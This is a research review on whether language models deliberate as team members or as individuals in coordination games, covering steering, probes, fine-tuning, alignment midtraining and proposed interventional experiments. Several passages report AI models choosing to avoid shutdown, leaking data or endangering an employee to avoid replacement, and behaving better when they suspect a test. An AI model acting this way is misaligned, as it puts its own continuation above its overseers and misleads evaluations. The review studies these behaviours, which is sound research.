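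Despite its label, the feature may only reflect what the prompt is about. When the researchers told the model to be altruistic, it began to accept offers of 10 tokens instead of holding out for more than 30. Its three most active features, which an observer would look at first, stayed almost the same, so they didn't show what had changed its decisions.

The meaning of "altruism" in this experiment is also unclear. Fan and colleagues treat accepting a low offer as altruistic, but a player who cares only about her own tokens should accept any offer, since refusing leaves her with nothing. A player who wants the highest total should accept too, because a refusal destroys all 100 tokens. A higher acceptance rate could therefore reflect altruism, self-interest or group reasoning.

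The same problem affects the probe they trained for this game. They labelled activations "high altruism" when the model accepted an offer and "low altruism" when it refused. Because the model mostly accepted large offers and refused small ones, the probe could have learned to detect offer size instead of altruism. Steering along the probe's direction did shift the point at which the model accepted, so the direction can be used to control acceptance even though it may not represent altruism.

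Fan and colleagues had a model choose between 50 tokens for certain and an even chance of winning a larger or smaller prize. Telling the model to be "barely risky" had no effect, while "slightly risky" made it gamble for prizes of only 20 to 25 tokens. Steering, by contrast, gradually moved the point at which it switched between the two options. Such control would be useful for studying how models decide in groups, which Fan and colleagues leave to future work.

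Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen show how much a feature's label can differ from its effect. In Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, one feature was most active in texts where the model explained that it was an AI and compared itself with humans, so its label described it as an AI disclaimer. If the label also described the feature's effect, turning the feature down should only have produced fewer disclaimers.

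The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, but the share written in a collective voice rose from 5.6% to 100%. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen counted an answer as collective if its first three sentences contained at least two words such as "we" or "our", and more of these than words such as "I" or "my". The text remained about as varied and fluent as before.

Earlier studies found similar results. In one, even confident explanations of what a neuron represents were little help in predicting what it causes. In another, the features that respond most strongly to a concept were rarely the ones that make a model produce it.

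In the Gemma experiment, changing a single direction made "we" appear in every answer. The prompts were open questions, such as what topic the model found fascinating, so there was no partner or joint decision for "we" to refer to.

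## Does training on group-minded choices or texts change how a model decides?

Unlike steering or a team prompt, training changes the model itself, so it can also affect answers to prompts that don't mention a team. A developer who wants a group-minded model could train it on at least three kinds of text.

Computed choices are training examples that pair a game's payoffs with the action a rule recommends. To choose correctly in new games, a model has to learn something that works like the rule. It might instead learn a shortcut that happens to be right in most of the examples, such as "cooperate first, then defect".

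In-character dialogues show someone speaking as "we" on many subjects. A model trained on them learns the voice and might also learn how the character makes decisions, but it can predict much of the text from the pronouns and tone alone.

Documents describe an outlook in the third person. For example, an invented news report might present an AI system that looks for the best joint plan and does its part, and explain why. Training on this report gives the model an expectation about how such a system behaves, and perhaps a reason that connects the examples it sees later in training.

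Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains a model on text written from a group's point of view and then tests its choices in games. The closest work puts group wording in prompts. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026), for example, tells models to consider themselves members of one of 165 groups and has them complete sentences such as "We are so ___". This measures what a model associates with its assigned group, but involves no joint decision. The evidence on training with dialogues and documents therefore comes from models trained on other characters and values, and applies to group deliberation only by analogy. Researchers have, however, trained models on choices computed with a rule that resembles group reasoning.

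### A formula for "what if everyone did this?"

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, fine-tuned GPT-4o into two agents. One was *homo economicus*, who maximises their own expected payoff. The other was *homo moralis*, a type defined by the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull, who also cares about what would happen if everybody acted the same way. For *homo moralis*, the value of a strategy is

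(1 − κ) × (my expected payoff if the other player does what I expect) + κ × (my expected payoff if the other player does the same as I do).

The number κ says how much the moral question counts. Lu and colleagues set it to 0.5, which gives the two parts equal weight.

In Hi-Lo, suppose Ann is a *homo moralis* and Ben picks Hi with probability p. Hi is then worth 0.5 × 2p + 0.5 × 2 = 1 + p to her, and Lo is worth 0.5 × (1 − p) + 0.5 × 1 = 1 − p/2. She picks Hi if there is any chance that Ben will, whereas a benefactor picks it only if p is above one third. Like a team reasoner, she compares Hi-Hi with Lo-Lo, so she hardly needs to predict what Ben will do.

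But she still asks what "I" should do, and half of her answer depends on a forecast. For the other half, she imagines that everyone complies, even when she knows that some people won't. Bacharach's team reasoner asks which rule is best given that some players aren't reasoning as members of the team, which can lead to a different choice.

In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma with an unreliable team, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator loses 3. If there is an even chance that the other player is group-minded, a team reasoner cooperates. *Homo moralis* defects, even if she expects every group-minded player to cooperate, because she values cooperating at 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and defecting at 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.75. In Hi-Lo with the same even chance of a teammate, and everyone else playing Lo, the team reasoner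 plays the safer Lo and *homo moralis* plays Hi.

The question also works badly when a plan needs people to do different things. If one person should hold the ladder while another paints, asking "what if everyone held the ladder?" leads to rejecting a good plan. *Homo moralis* can avoid this by asking what would happen if everyone followed a rule that assigns tasks by role, but only if the roles are clear to everyone.

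### What 400 examples changed

Lu and colleagues trained each agent on 400 examples of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. Every example had different payoffs. A program worked out the best strategy for the agent, assuming that the other player would cooperate as often as people had in an earlier experiment. The strategy covered moving first, replying to cooperation and replying to defection. The model learned to reproduce the calculation along with the answer. In 80% of the examples, the right answer for the agent differed from what altruism or a dislike of inequality would recommend. A sample from the training data uses action names such as LEFT and RIGHT, so an agent trained on such examples can't choose an action because its name sounds cooperative.

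Before training, GPT-4o cooperated 97% of the time when it moved first and 98% of the time in reply to cooperation, and the payoffs made little difference. People in the earlier experiment cooperated 30% and 31% of the time, respectively. GPT-4o still cooperated at high rates when the prompt described it as self-interested or as moral.

After training, Lu and colleagues tested the agents on six versions of the game, 50 times each. Two are especially informative. In one, mutual cooperation pays 45 each, while a lone defector gets 90 and the cooperator gets 10, so the pair gets 90 in total if both cooperate but 100 if only one does. In the other, mutual cooperation pays 55 each, for a total of 110. The table shows how often each agent cooperated after the other player had cooperated.

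| Agent | Pair does best if only one cooperates | Pair does best if both cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before training | 90% | 100% |
| Self-interested agent | 0% | 0% |
| Moral agent | 32% | 100% |

The moral agent's choice changed when the best combination of actions changed, as group deliberation requires, while GPT-4o's barely changed. The agents answered in at most 20 characters, so they didn't write out the calculation before choosing.

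However, only one of the six versions favoured a lone cooperator, and the formula doesn't fully explain the switch. In the version that pays 55 each, the moral agent's stated forecast was that about 90% of first movers would cooperate. Given that forecast, the formula gives about 58 for defecting in reply and about 53 for cooperating, yet the agent cooperated every time. It may have learned to compare the pair's totals, which is closer to team reasoning than the formula it trained on, or it may have learned a cruder rule that happens to produce the same choices.

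The self-interested agent learned a shortcut: it cooperated every time it moved first, even when its own stated forecasts implied that defecting would earn more. Lu and colleagues suspect that their selection of training examples caused this, because cooperating first was the right answer in many of them.

They also estimated κ from each agent's choices. It rose from 0.05 in GPT-4o to 0.41 in the moral agent, fairly close to the 0.5 used in training. But it also rose to 0.17 in the self-interested agent, where it should have been 0.

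### Outside the trained game

In the Ultimatum Game, both trained agents almost always rejected the most unequal offer, contrary to their own decision rules. The offer gave the responder 15 points and the proposer 85, while a refusal left each with 10, so a responder following self-interest, *homo moralis* or team reasoning would accept. GPT-4o accepted it 54% of the time before training. The moral agent accepted it 2% of the time, and the self-interested agent never did.

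The agents also played two companies that repeatedly set prices for similar products. If each company maximises its own profit, both charge 1.47, but they would each earn most if both charged 1.93. *Homo moralis* cares about its profit if both companies charge the same price, so it should charge more than 1.47. Two companies reasoning as a team would charge 1.93.

| Agents setting the prices | Prompt about long-run profit | Prompt about undercutting rivals |
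|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before training | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Self-interested agents | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Moral agents | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The moral agents charged the least under both prompts, and under one of them their prices were lower than competition alone would produce. Lu and colleagues call this consistent with a preference for outcomes that everyone could adopt. That explanation requires counting customers as part of "everyone", but the formula includes only the two players. A simpler explanation is that the agents associate being moral with charging fair prices, which would mean they learned a character as well as a rule. Each condition had only three runs, so small price differences may be due to chance.

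Lu and colleagues also asked the agents how willing they would be, from 0 to 100, to buy a self-driving car that sacrifices its passengers when this saves more lives. The self-interested agent answered 20 on average with a family member on board and 88 with a coworker. The moral agent answered 66 and 67, and Lu and colleagues attribute this similarity to its treating everyone alike. But GPT-4o answered 66 and 71 before training, so the training explains little of the similarity.

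A developer could also reward a model for good results instead of giving it worked examples. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) describes models trained this way on games like Avalon, in which players with hidden roles discuss and vote. The trained agents became particularly good at inferring other players' roles and predicting their decisions. They learned to sway votes when the reward explicitly measured that effect. An agent in the individual mode needs to predict what others will do, so a model rewarded for its team's success could become good at helping the team without ever reasoning about what the team should do.

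### Speaking in character

The best available evidence on dialogues in character concerns what a model represents as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. A model playing Darwin will say that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, as people believed in his day. The researchers examined whether the model's activations also change so that it represents the claim as true.

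They trained a probe on 800 true and 800 false statements and set its scale so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. For each character, they then scored 120 false claims that the character would have believed and 120 false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

They gave the models their characters in several ways. A prompt could describe the character, or the model could read up to 32 biographical questions and answers. In persona fine-tuning, the model trained on 300 answers written in the character's voice. In character training, the model first learned to prefer answers that fit a short statement of the character's outlook over its own ordinary answers. It then trained on text in which it reflected on itself as the character.

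For comparison, the researchers included emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrowly harmful examples becomes harmful much more generally. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B. The shift is how much training changed the probe's score for the false claims.

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defended the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim later |
|---|---|---|---|
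| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The models imitated their characters convincingly even when the probe's scores hardly changed. After persona fine-tuning, they identified as the character in 98% of answers to questions about who they were. But when the researchers wrote one of the character's false beliefs as the model's own answer and then asked "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", the model usually retracted it.

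Character training made behaviour much firmer than persona fine-tuning did, and shifted the probe reading somewhat more (+0.09 compared with +0.04 in the smaller Qwen3 8B). However, the probe and the behavioural test don't measure the same thing, since the character-trained model defended its claims slightly more often than the misaligned one but shifted less than half as much. That comparison is only rough, because the misaligned models faced different claims, such as denials of historical atrocities.

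Prompts and persona fine-tuning affected the models' activations. The probe gave higher scores to false claims the character would have believed than to similar ones the character would have rejected. The models therefore represented what the character would accept, while mostly preserving their own representation of what is true.

### From beliefs to reasons

A truth probe can't show directly how a model weighs reasons. Two players can agree on every fact about Hi-Lo, including the payoffs, while one asks "What should I do?" and the other asks "What should we do?" Training could therefore change how a model deliberates, even if the model is only playing a role, without changing its probe scores. The scores could also change when the way it deliberates has not.

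Some premises of team reasoning are claims of fact, though. Ann has to accept that she and Ben are members of a team and that both of them know it. If a model writes "my partner is a teammate" while its activations represent this as false, its choice may depend on something other than that premise. Researchers could use truth probes to check whether the model represents the statement as true.

I doubt such premises would behave quite like belief in the aether. A model was trained on a lot of text that contradicts the aether's existence, so a character's belief in it has to compete with what the model already knows. Nothing comparable contradicts the claim that an unfamiliar partner is a teammate, and even a prompt might be enough to make a model represent it as true. The same may apply to goals, since caring about a group's success doesn't conflict with any fact. Character training could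 therefore change a model's goals more easily than what it represents as true.

The last column of the table comes closest to measuring whether a model weighs reasons. Sturgeon and colleagues asked a further question whose answer depends on the character's claim, and checked whether the model reasoned from that claim. Models did so twice as often after character training as after persona fine-tuning. If group-minded dialogues work the same way, 300 answers full of "we" would mostly teach a way of talking. Training that also covers the group's outlook and the model's place in the group would have a better chance of affecting later decisions.

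### Documents that describe an outlook

Training on documents about how AI systems behave can change a model's choices, at least in simple tests. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied the training text about AI. For one model, about 1% of the training text was invented articles, stories and textbook chapters in which an AI faces a difficult situation and acts as its developers intend. For another, a similar share described AIs that misbehave.

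The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios, each with a good and a bad option. The bad option usually offered the AI some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown. A model trained on ordinary text chose the bad option 45% of the time. The model that was also trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose it 9% of the time, and the one trained on text about badly behaved AIs chose it 51% of the time.

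The invented documents described situations similar to those in the test, so the first model could have learned the answers fairly directly from them. But on a separate set of questions that had no matching documents, training on documents about well-behaved AIs still reduced bad choices from 40% to 6%. Training on documents about badly behaved AIs made no difference on these questions.

A model trained on many stories about AIs acting as good teammates might choose teamwork too. The tests don't show whether it would work out what the team needs, because a model can pick the better of two described actions by recognising which one the AIs in those stories would take.

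In *Model Spec Midtraining*, a study from Anthropic's research blog, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on different documents and then fine-tuned both on the same examples. The examples expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's attributed them to a liking for American things.

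The two models then generalised differently. The first preferred affordable items in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. The documents affected which reason each model learned from the same choices.

Several reasons can usually explain cooperative examples too. A model trained on games where being friendly is also best for the team could learn to be friendly or to do its part in the best combination of actions. The cheese experiment suggests that documents explaining the second reason could affect which one it learns. Finding out which it learned would take games in which friendliness hurts the team.

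Li and colleagues also tested the method on a model's actions. A model acting as a company's email agent discovered that it might be replaced, and could prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The documents discussed why fear of being shut down can distort an agent's judgment. Training on these documents and fine-tuning on short conversations reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning without the documents, on conversations with written reasoning, reduced the rates to 48% and 14%. With enough fine-tuning data, however, this second method matched the first in Qwen3-32B.

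Explanations also affected how the models applied rules. When the documents listed rules without reasons, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted them to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Adding the values behind the rules reduced this to 2%, while adding more detailed rules instead reduced it to 12%. A model that has learned the rule "support your team" without the reasons for it might similarly describe whatever it does as support.

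### How long the effects last

Developers usually train a model further after midtraining, which can weaken the effect of the midtraining documents. Tice and colleagues put their models through standard assistant training, using about two million conversations and then preference training. When also prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs now also did better than the ordinary one, so the documents don't always have the effect their content suggests.

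OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a harder test. The researchers started with three copies of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. Using 230,000 of the documents from *Alignment Pretraining*, they trained one copy on text about well-behaved AIs and another on text about badly behaved ones. The third copy skipped this stage. They then trained all three to reason at length about mathematics, coding and similar problems.

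On the multiple-choice scenarios, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. In more realistic conversations, the two copies that had read documents scored about the same on most tests, and each did as well as or better than the copy that hadn't. On tasks where the model acts as an agent, the three copies' average scores didn't differ significantly.

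OpenAI suggests that training on documents about good or bad AI behaviour may simply make the topic more prominent to the model. Similarly, any improvement from training on documents about teams might come from exposure to the topic of teamwork in general. This is a good reason to compare models trained on closely matched sets of documents.

The results from OpenAI and Anthropic don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic's researchers followed the documents with examples of the behaviour that the documents explained, and neither the documents nor the examples alone came close to the effect of both together. OpenAI's researchers left examples of good conduct out of the later training to isolate the effect of the documents. Documents may therefore work mainly by shaping what a model learns from later examples.

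The effects of a small amount of training can wear off quickly. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that presented concern for animals as a normal part of competent work. The trained model scored 77% on 26 questions about animal welfare, graded by another language model. A model trained on questions and answers with similar content scored 40%. The difference disappeared after both models trained on 5,000 unrelated examples.

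Even the original advantage is hard to interpret, because the documents contained 5.12 million tokens (words or pieces of words) about compassion and the answers only 0.19 million. The test also graded what the models wrote about animals, so it can't show whether they would act differently.

*Alignment Pretraining* used far more text, which may partly explain why its effects lasted longer. Quantity can't be the whole explanation, since OpenAI's model was trained on about 340 million tokens and the effects still faded outside the multiple-choice scenarios. A group outlook learned from documents could fade in the same way, and would probably last longest on questions that resemble the documents.

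### What ordinary post-training does to cooperation

Training unrelated to groups can also change how a model cooperates. In *COOPSHIFT*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared seven model families at three stages: after pretraining, after fine-tuning on example answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played seven games for 200 rounds, seeing either the last two or the last 40 rounds. In six of the games, each player chose whether to cooperate.

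Showing the models 40 past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point on average in the pretrained models, by 8 points after fine-tuning, and by 11 after the further training. Cooperation fell in all seven families at both later stages. *The Memory Curse* had already found that a longer record often reduces cooperation, and these results suggest that post-training strengthens the effect.

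When 40 rounds were visible, the later stages also responded more to payoffs in most of the games. In one game, players contribute to a shared pool, and the experimenters varied how much each contributed unit returned to every player. The table shows average contribution rates.

| Stage | Each unit returns 0.8 | Each unit returns 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 59.8% | 57.2% |
| Fine-tuned on examples | 43.2% | 33.7% |
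| Trained further | 42.2% | 31.4% |

Whether a model's response to payoffs suggests group deliberation depends on which payoffs it responds to. Contributing raises the group's total at both levels of return, so a team reasoner who can count on the others should contribute everything either way. A player who cares about the private cost should contribute less when the return falls. The larger drop in contributions after post-training therefore looks more like individual reasoning.

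The pretrained models may not have been group-minded either. In a game where players could pay a cost to benefit two others, they cooperated about 54% of the time whether the total benefit was 2.4 or 1.1 times the cost, which could be close to choosing at random. The fully trained models cooperated about 9% to 12% of the time, even though cooperating always raised the group's total.

In another game, the Volunteer's Dilemma, more cooperation isn't always better for the group. Everyone benefits if at least one player volunteers, but every volunteer pays a cost, so a second volunteer adds cost without adding benefit. Suppose three players can't take turns and each volunteers with the same probability x. If the cost is a fraction ρ of the benefit, the average payoff is proportional to 1 − (1 − x)³ − ρx, which is highest when 3(1 − x)² = ρ. The group therefore does best if each player volunteers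 about 80% of the time when ρ is 0.125, and about 46% when it is 0.875.

Over that range of costs, the pretrained models' rate of volunteering fell from 81% to 70%, and the fully trained models' rate fell from 46% to 34%. Both drops were much smaller than the 34 points that a team of three should aim for. This comparison is only illustrative, because players who meet for 200 rounds could also take turns. Still, the pretrained models' higher rate shouldn't be read as greater concern for the group, since they volunteered too much at the highest cost.

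Liu and colleagues also told models that they were in the final round of the contribution game. Whatever happened in earlier rounds, a self-interested player should then withhold and a benefactor should contribute. But showing models the record of earlier rounds lowered contributions by about 16 points on average in the fine-tuned models and 12 in the further-trained ones, though the drop in the further-trained models varied widely between model families. A team reasoner might use the record to judge whether the others are still teammates. Contributions would also fall if the models simply tended to copy or punish what other players had done.

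Post-training can raise cooperation as well as lower it. The researchers followed one model family, Nemotron-Cascade, through seven stages, and a later round of instruction-following training raised its average cooperation again. Even after that round, a longer record reduced cooperation more than it had in the pretrained model.

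## What experiment would settle the question for a given model?

Prompts and training can both change how often a model cooperates, but such changes are weak evidence about how it reasons. An experimenter could learn more by separately changing the wording, the goal, the payoffs and what the model expects its partner to do. Nobody seems to have run the experiment proposed below, so the results mentioned are predictions or invented examples.

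### Separating "we" from the goal

The model plays Hi-Lo with neutral labels under four versions of the prompt. The prompt asks either "What should I do?" or "What should we do?", and sets the goal as either the highest total payoff for both players or the highest payoff for the model itself. Asking what "we" should do to maximise "my" payoff sounds odd, but the experimenter needs that combination to separate the effect of the pronoun from the effect of the goal that usually comes with it.

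In each version, the experimenter also varies whether each player gets 2 if both choose Circle and 1 if both choose Square, or the reverse. The prompt gives the partner either a 90% chance of choosing Circle or a 90% chance of choosing Square.

Suppose two players each choose Square or Circle. Square-Square pays 2, Circle-Circle pays 1, and a mismatch pays nothing. If the forecast gives her partner a 90% chance of choosing Circle, an individual reasoner chooses Circle, whether she is selfish or cares about the group, because Circle brings her 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 on average and Square only 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. A simple group reasoner ignores the forecast and chooses Square, which is her part in the pair that pays 2.

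The experiment works only if the forecast puts the chance that the partner picks the worse option above two thirds, because otherwise the two reasoners make the same choice.

The experimenter can then give the model two scores for each version of the prompt. The payoff score is how many percentage points the model's choices shift when the other pair becomes the better one. The forecast score is how many points they shift when the forecast reverses. If a model scores 20 for payoffs and 70 for the forecast when the question says "I", but 65 and 25 when it says "we", the pronoun has changed what the choice depends on. If both scores stay the same and only the explanations change, the model has learned only to talk differently.

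The stated goal shouldn't matter in Hi-Lo, where both players always get the same payoff, so the experimenter also needs games in which the players' interests conflict. If the model's choices in those games change with the goal but not with the pronoun, the model may just be following instructions.

Each question also needs several paraphrases, so that the experimenter can compare the effect of the pronoun with that of an unrelated rewording.

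### Training on the same choices for different reasons

For training, the experimenter makes several copies of one model and gives each a different set of texts.

| Copy | Training text |
|---|---|
| A | Games and choices, explained by the best pair, in "we" |
| B | The same games and choices, explained by the best pair, in "I" |
| C | The same games and choices, explained by a forecast of the partner, in "I" |
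| D | Conversations full of "we" that contain no choices |
| E | The same games and choices, without explanations |
| F | No further training |

In copy A's texts, a player might write "We do best if we both choose Circle, so I choose Circle." In copy B's texts, the player might write "I see that the best pair is Circle and Circle, so I do my part," and in copy C's, "I expect the other player to choose Circle, so I do best with Circle." All three explanations lead to the same choice, because the partner will probably choose the better option in every training game.

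The experimenter then tests the copies on new games in which the partner will probably choose the worse option. A difference between A and B would come from the pronoun, and a difference between B and C from the reasoning. B and C may well differ, as the two models in the cheese experiment did. If D constantly says "we" but scores the same as F, it has learned only to talk like a member of a group.

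Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, proposes a similar comparison for another purpose. His "Simulation Theology" is an invented worldview for AI systems, in which our universe is a simulation that an outside optimiser runs to get training data from human lives. An AI that harmed humanity would risk having the simulation shut down, which would end the AI too. Habdank hasn't trained a model on this worldview. He proposes comparing it with eight alternatives, including a placebo worldview with no bearing on good behaviour and a plain list of the rules that Simulation Theology implies. All the trained models would get the same amount of text and computing power and the same training method.

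As a counterpart to the plain-rules version, another copy could train on the bare instruction "find the best pair and do your part", repeated in many forms. If it did as well as A and B, the worked explanations would be unnecessary.

### Testing an algorithm from the inside

Scores based on a model's choices can't show which quantities the model used to make those choices. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops it as a foundation for research on what happens inside models. If an algorithm correctly describes a model, changing a quantity in the algorithm should have the same effect as changing the corresponding quantity in the model.

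Researchers test this in five steps.

1. They write down an algorithm, including the quantities it computes on the way to an answer.
2. They run the model on two prompts that differ in one of these quantities and record its activations.
3. They pick a part of the activations that might store the quantity.
4. They run the model on one prompt again, but replace that part with its value from the other prompt.
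5. They compare the model's new answer with the one the algorithm gives after the same replacement.

The replacement is called an interchange intervention. If a single direction stores the quantity, the intervention is the same as the clamping described earlier, with the new value taken from another prompt. Interchange intervention accuracy is how often the model and the algorithm give the same answer after such a replacement.

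A model may spread one quantity over thousands of numbers. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, a program that learns which directions to replace so that the replacements have the effects a proposed algorithm predicts as often as possible. The paper also includes a network that answers every question correctly but does not always match a proposed algorithm under intervention. Correct answers therefore don't show that a network uses a particular algorithm.

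In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Wu, Geiger and colleagues applied an extended version of this method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They told Alpaca to say yes only if a price lay between two limits. With limits of $1.30 and $8.55, for example, it should say yes to $3.50 and no to $9.50.

At least four algorithms would perfectly solve the task of checking whether a price lies between two limits. One checks whether the price is above the lower limit and combines the result with the upper limit at the end. Another checks each limit separately. A third finds the midpoint of the limits and measures how far the price is from it, and a fourth stores the two limits together as an interval.

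The algorithms imply different results when a value inside the model is replaced. Suppose Alpaca is about to say yes to $3.50, and the researchers copy in the value "not above the lower limit" from a prompt whose price was too low. If Alpaca uses that value, it should now say no.

For the two algorithms that check limits, the accuracy reached at least 0.85, as high as Alpaca's accuracy on the task itself. For the other two it peaked at about 0.72, compared with about 0.60 for random directions. The experiment distinguished between algorithms that give identical answers, as a test of group deliberation would have to. But it didn't settle which of the two limit-checking algorithms Alpaca uses, and checking a price is much simpler than predicting a partner.

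### Replacing a forecast or a goal in Hi-Lo

Two short algorithms are enough for a first test. The individual algorithm stores p, the forecast probability that the partner chooses Circle. It multiplies each matching payoff by the probability of that match and picks the option with the higher result. The group algorithm stores the best pair of choices and picks the model's choice from that pair.

Suppose Circle-Circle is worth 2, Square-Square is worth 1, and the partner has a 90% chance of choosing Circle. Both algorithms choose Circle. The experimenter then copies in the forecast from a prompt in which the partner has a 90% chance of choosing Square. In the individual algorithm, Circle is now worth 0.2 and Square 0.9, so the choice switches to Square. The group algorithm still chooses Circle.

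In another run, the experimenter leaves the forecast unchanged and copies in the best pair from a prompt in which Square-Square pays 2. The group algorithm switches to Square. The individual algorithm doesn't use the best pair, so it still chooses Circle. It would do so even if the copied activations also contained the new payoffs, because Circle would be worth 0.9 and Square only 0.2.

An individual reasoner might still work out the best pair to predict her partner: "Square-Square is best, he will see that, so he will choose Square." Copying in a new best pair would then change her forecast, and therefore her choice. To rule this out, the experimenter has to restore the original forecast after replacing the best pair, which is possible if the model stores the forecast in a later layer. If the choice still switches, the best pair affects it other than through the forecast.

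A model that reasons in writing may keep its forecast in the text as well as in its activations. The experimenter would then have to change the written forecast too, or ask for an answer without written reasoning.

### A group reasoner who checks for teammates

The group algorithm above ignores the partner, but Bacharach's team reasoner plays Hi only if the probability w that a given player is a team reasoner is high enough (above two thirds, if players who aren't team reasoners play Lo). A forecast that the partner will play Lo might lower her estimate of w, so a choice that changes with the forecast doesn't prove that the model reasons individually.

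The experimenter can deal with this by splitting the forecast into two quantities, w and r, where r is the probability that a teammate plays Hi. An individual reasoner expects her partner to play Hi with probability w × r, and plays Hi herself if this is above one third. The cautious group reasoner considers only w, because she is deciding what teammates should do.

Suppose w is 80% and r is 90%. The individual reasoner estimates a 72% chance that her partner will play Hi, and both reasoners play Hi. If the experimenter lowers r to 10%, her estimate falls to 8%, so she switches to Lo while the group reasoner still plays Hi. If the experimenter instead keeps r at 90% and lowers w to 50%, her estimate is 45%. She still plays Hi, but the cautious group reasoner switches to Lo.

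Each change affects only one of them, so the two tests together are more informative than either alone. The experimenter can make both changes in the prompt or by copying activations. Copying has an advantage, because a prompt that says "teammates usually play Lo" might make a group reasoner doubt that they are teammates at all. Replacing only the stored value of r would leave w unchanged, provided that the model stores the two separately and doesn't later compute one from the other. Sun and Zhang found separate directions for a model's own altruism and the altruism it expects from others, which makes separate storage somewhat more plausible.

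### What each explanation predicts

The table compares the four explanations of a cooperative "we". "Wording only" refers to a model whose choice depends on something irrelevant, such as which option comes first.

| Test | Wording only | Word-triggered cooperation | Pro-group individual reasoning | Group mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask "we" instead of "I", with the same goal | Only the explanation changes | Picks a friendly-sounding option more often, if there is one | No change | Payoff score rises, if "we" prompts this mode |
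| Call the worse option "Cooperate" | No change | Switches to it | No change | No change |
| Make the other pair best, with a 90% forecast for the original option | No change | No change | No change | Switches |
| Reverse the forecast in the prompt | No change | No change | Switches | No change, unless it makes the partner seem not to be a teammate |
| Copy in the opposite forecast | No change | No change | Switches | No change, with the same exception |
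| Copy in the opposite best pair and restore the forecast | No change | No change | No change | Switches |
| Lower r from 90% to 10%, with w at 80% | No change | No change | Switches | No change |
| Lower w from 80% to 50%, with r at 90% | No change | No change | No change | Switches if cautious |

A real model's results will probably fall between the two explanations' predictions. For example, it might switch in 60% of the runs where group mode predicts a switch and in 30% of those where individual reasoning predicts one. The experimenter should therefore decide before seeing the results how large a shift would count as evidence for each explanation.

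### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a model chooses Circle about half the time, and the experimenter runs 200 trials for each combination of conditions. The standard error of the share of Circle choices in one combination is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two combinations is √2 times that, or about 5 points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 10 points either side of the measured difference. If "we" raises the share from 50% to 58%, the experimenter can't distinguish the effect from chance.

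Testing whether "we" matters more with one goal than with the other requires comparing four cells, which increases the margin of error to about 14 points. Halving any of these margins requires four times as many trials.

The calculation assumes independent trials. Running one prompt 200 times measures the model's behaviour on that prompt precisely, but the model may behave differently in another game. Running 200 different games once each would better test for a general way of reasoning. With an open model, the experimenter can read the probability of each answer directly instead of sampling, but still needs many games.

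### When the model recognises the game or the test

A model can recognise a game from its payoffs even when the actions have neutral labels. Payoffs of 3, 5, 1 and 0 appear in many discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Llama-3-8B cooperated far more when the prompt no longer named the game. To make recognition less likely, the experimenter can use unusual payoffs and games in which the two players' best actions differ, such as Circle for one and Square for the other. Asking the model afterwards whether it recognised the game would help identify the remaining cases.

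A model may also behave differently because it suspects a test. Habdank cites stress tests in which Claude misbehaved less when it said it was being tested than when it said the situation was real. In another study he cites, awareness of being evaluated caused models to take fewer covert actions. A payoff table looks like a test, and a prompt full of "we" suggests the answer the experimenter wants.

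To check for this, the experimenter can build the same choice into an ordinary work task. For example, the model and a partner agent each save a file in one of two formats, and they can combine their results only if the formats match. One format suits the project better, but a log shows that the partner usually picks the worse one. If the model looks for the best pair in the abstract game but follows the log at work, its group reasoning may be limited to situations that look like tests.

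### When a replacement works for the wrong reason

A program that searches thousands of directions for one with the right effect may find a direction that the model never uses for that purpose. For example, in *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a program to look for a rule that no competent model follows: male subjects take "is" and female subjects take "are". The program found directions in a small language model that, under intervention, made the rule appear to hold.

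It succeeded by combining two unrelated directions in the model. One distinguishes male from female subjects, and the other pushes the next word towards a singular or plural verb. A suitable combination makes the subject's gender influence whether the verb is singular or plural, even though gender has no such influence when the model runs normally.

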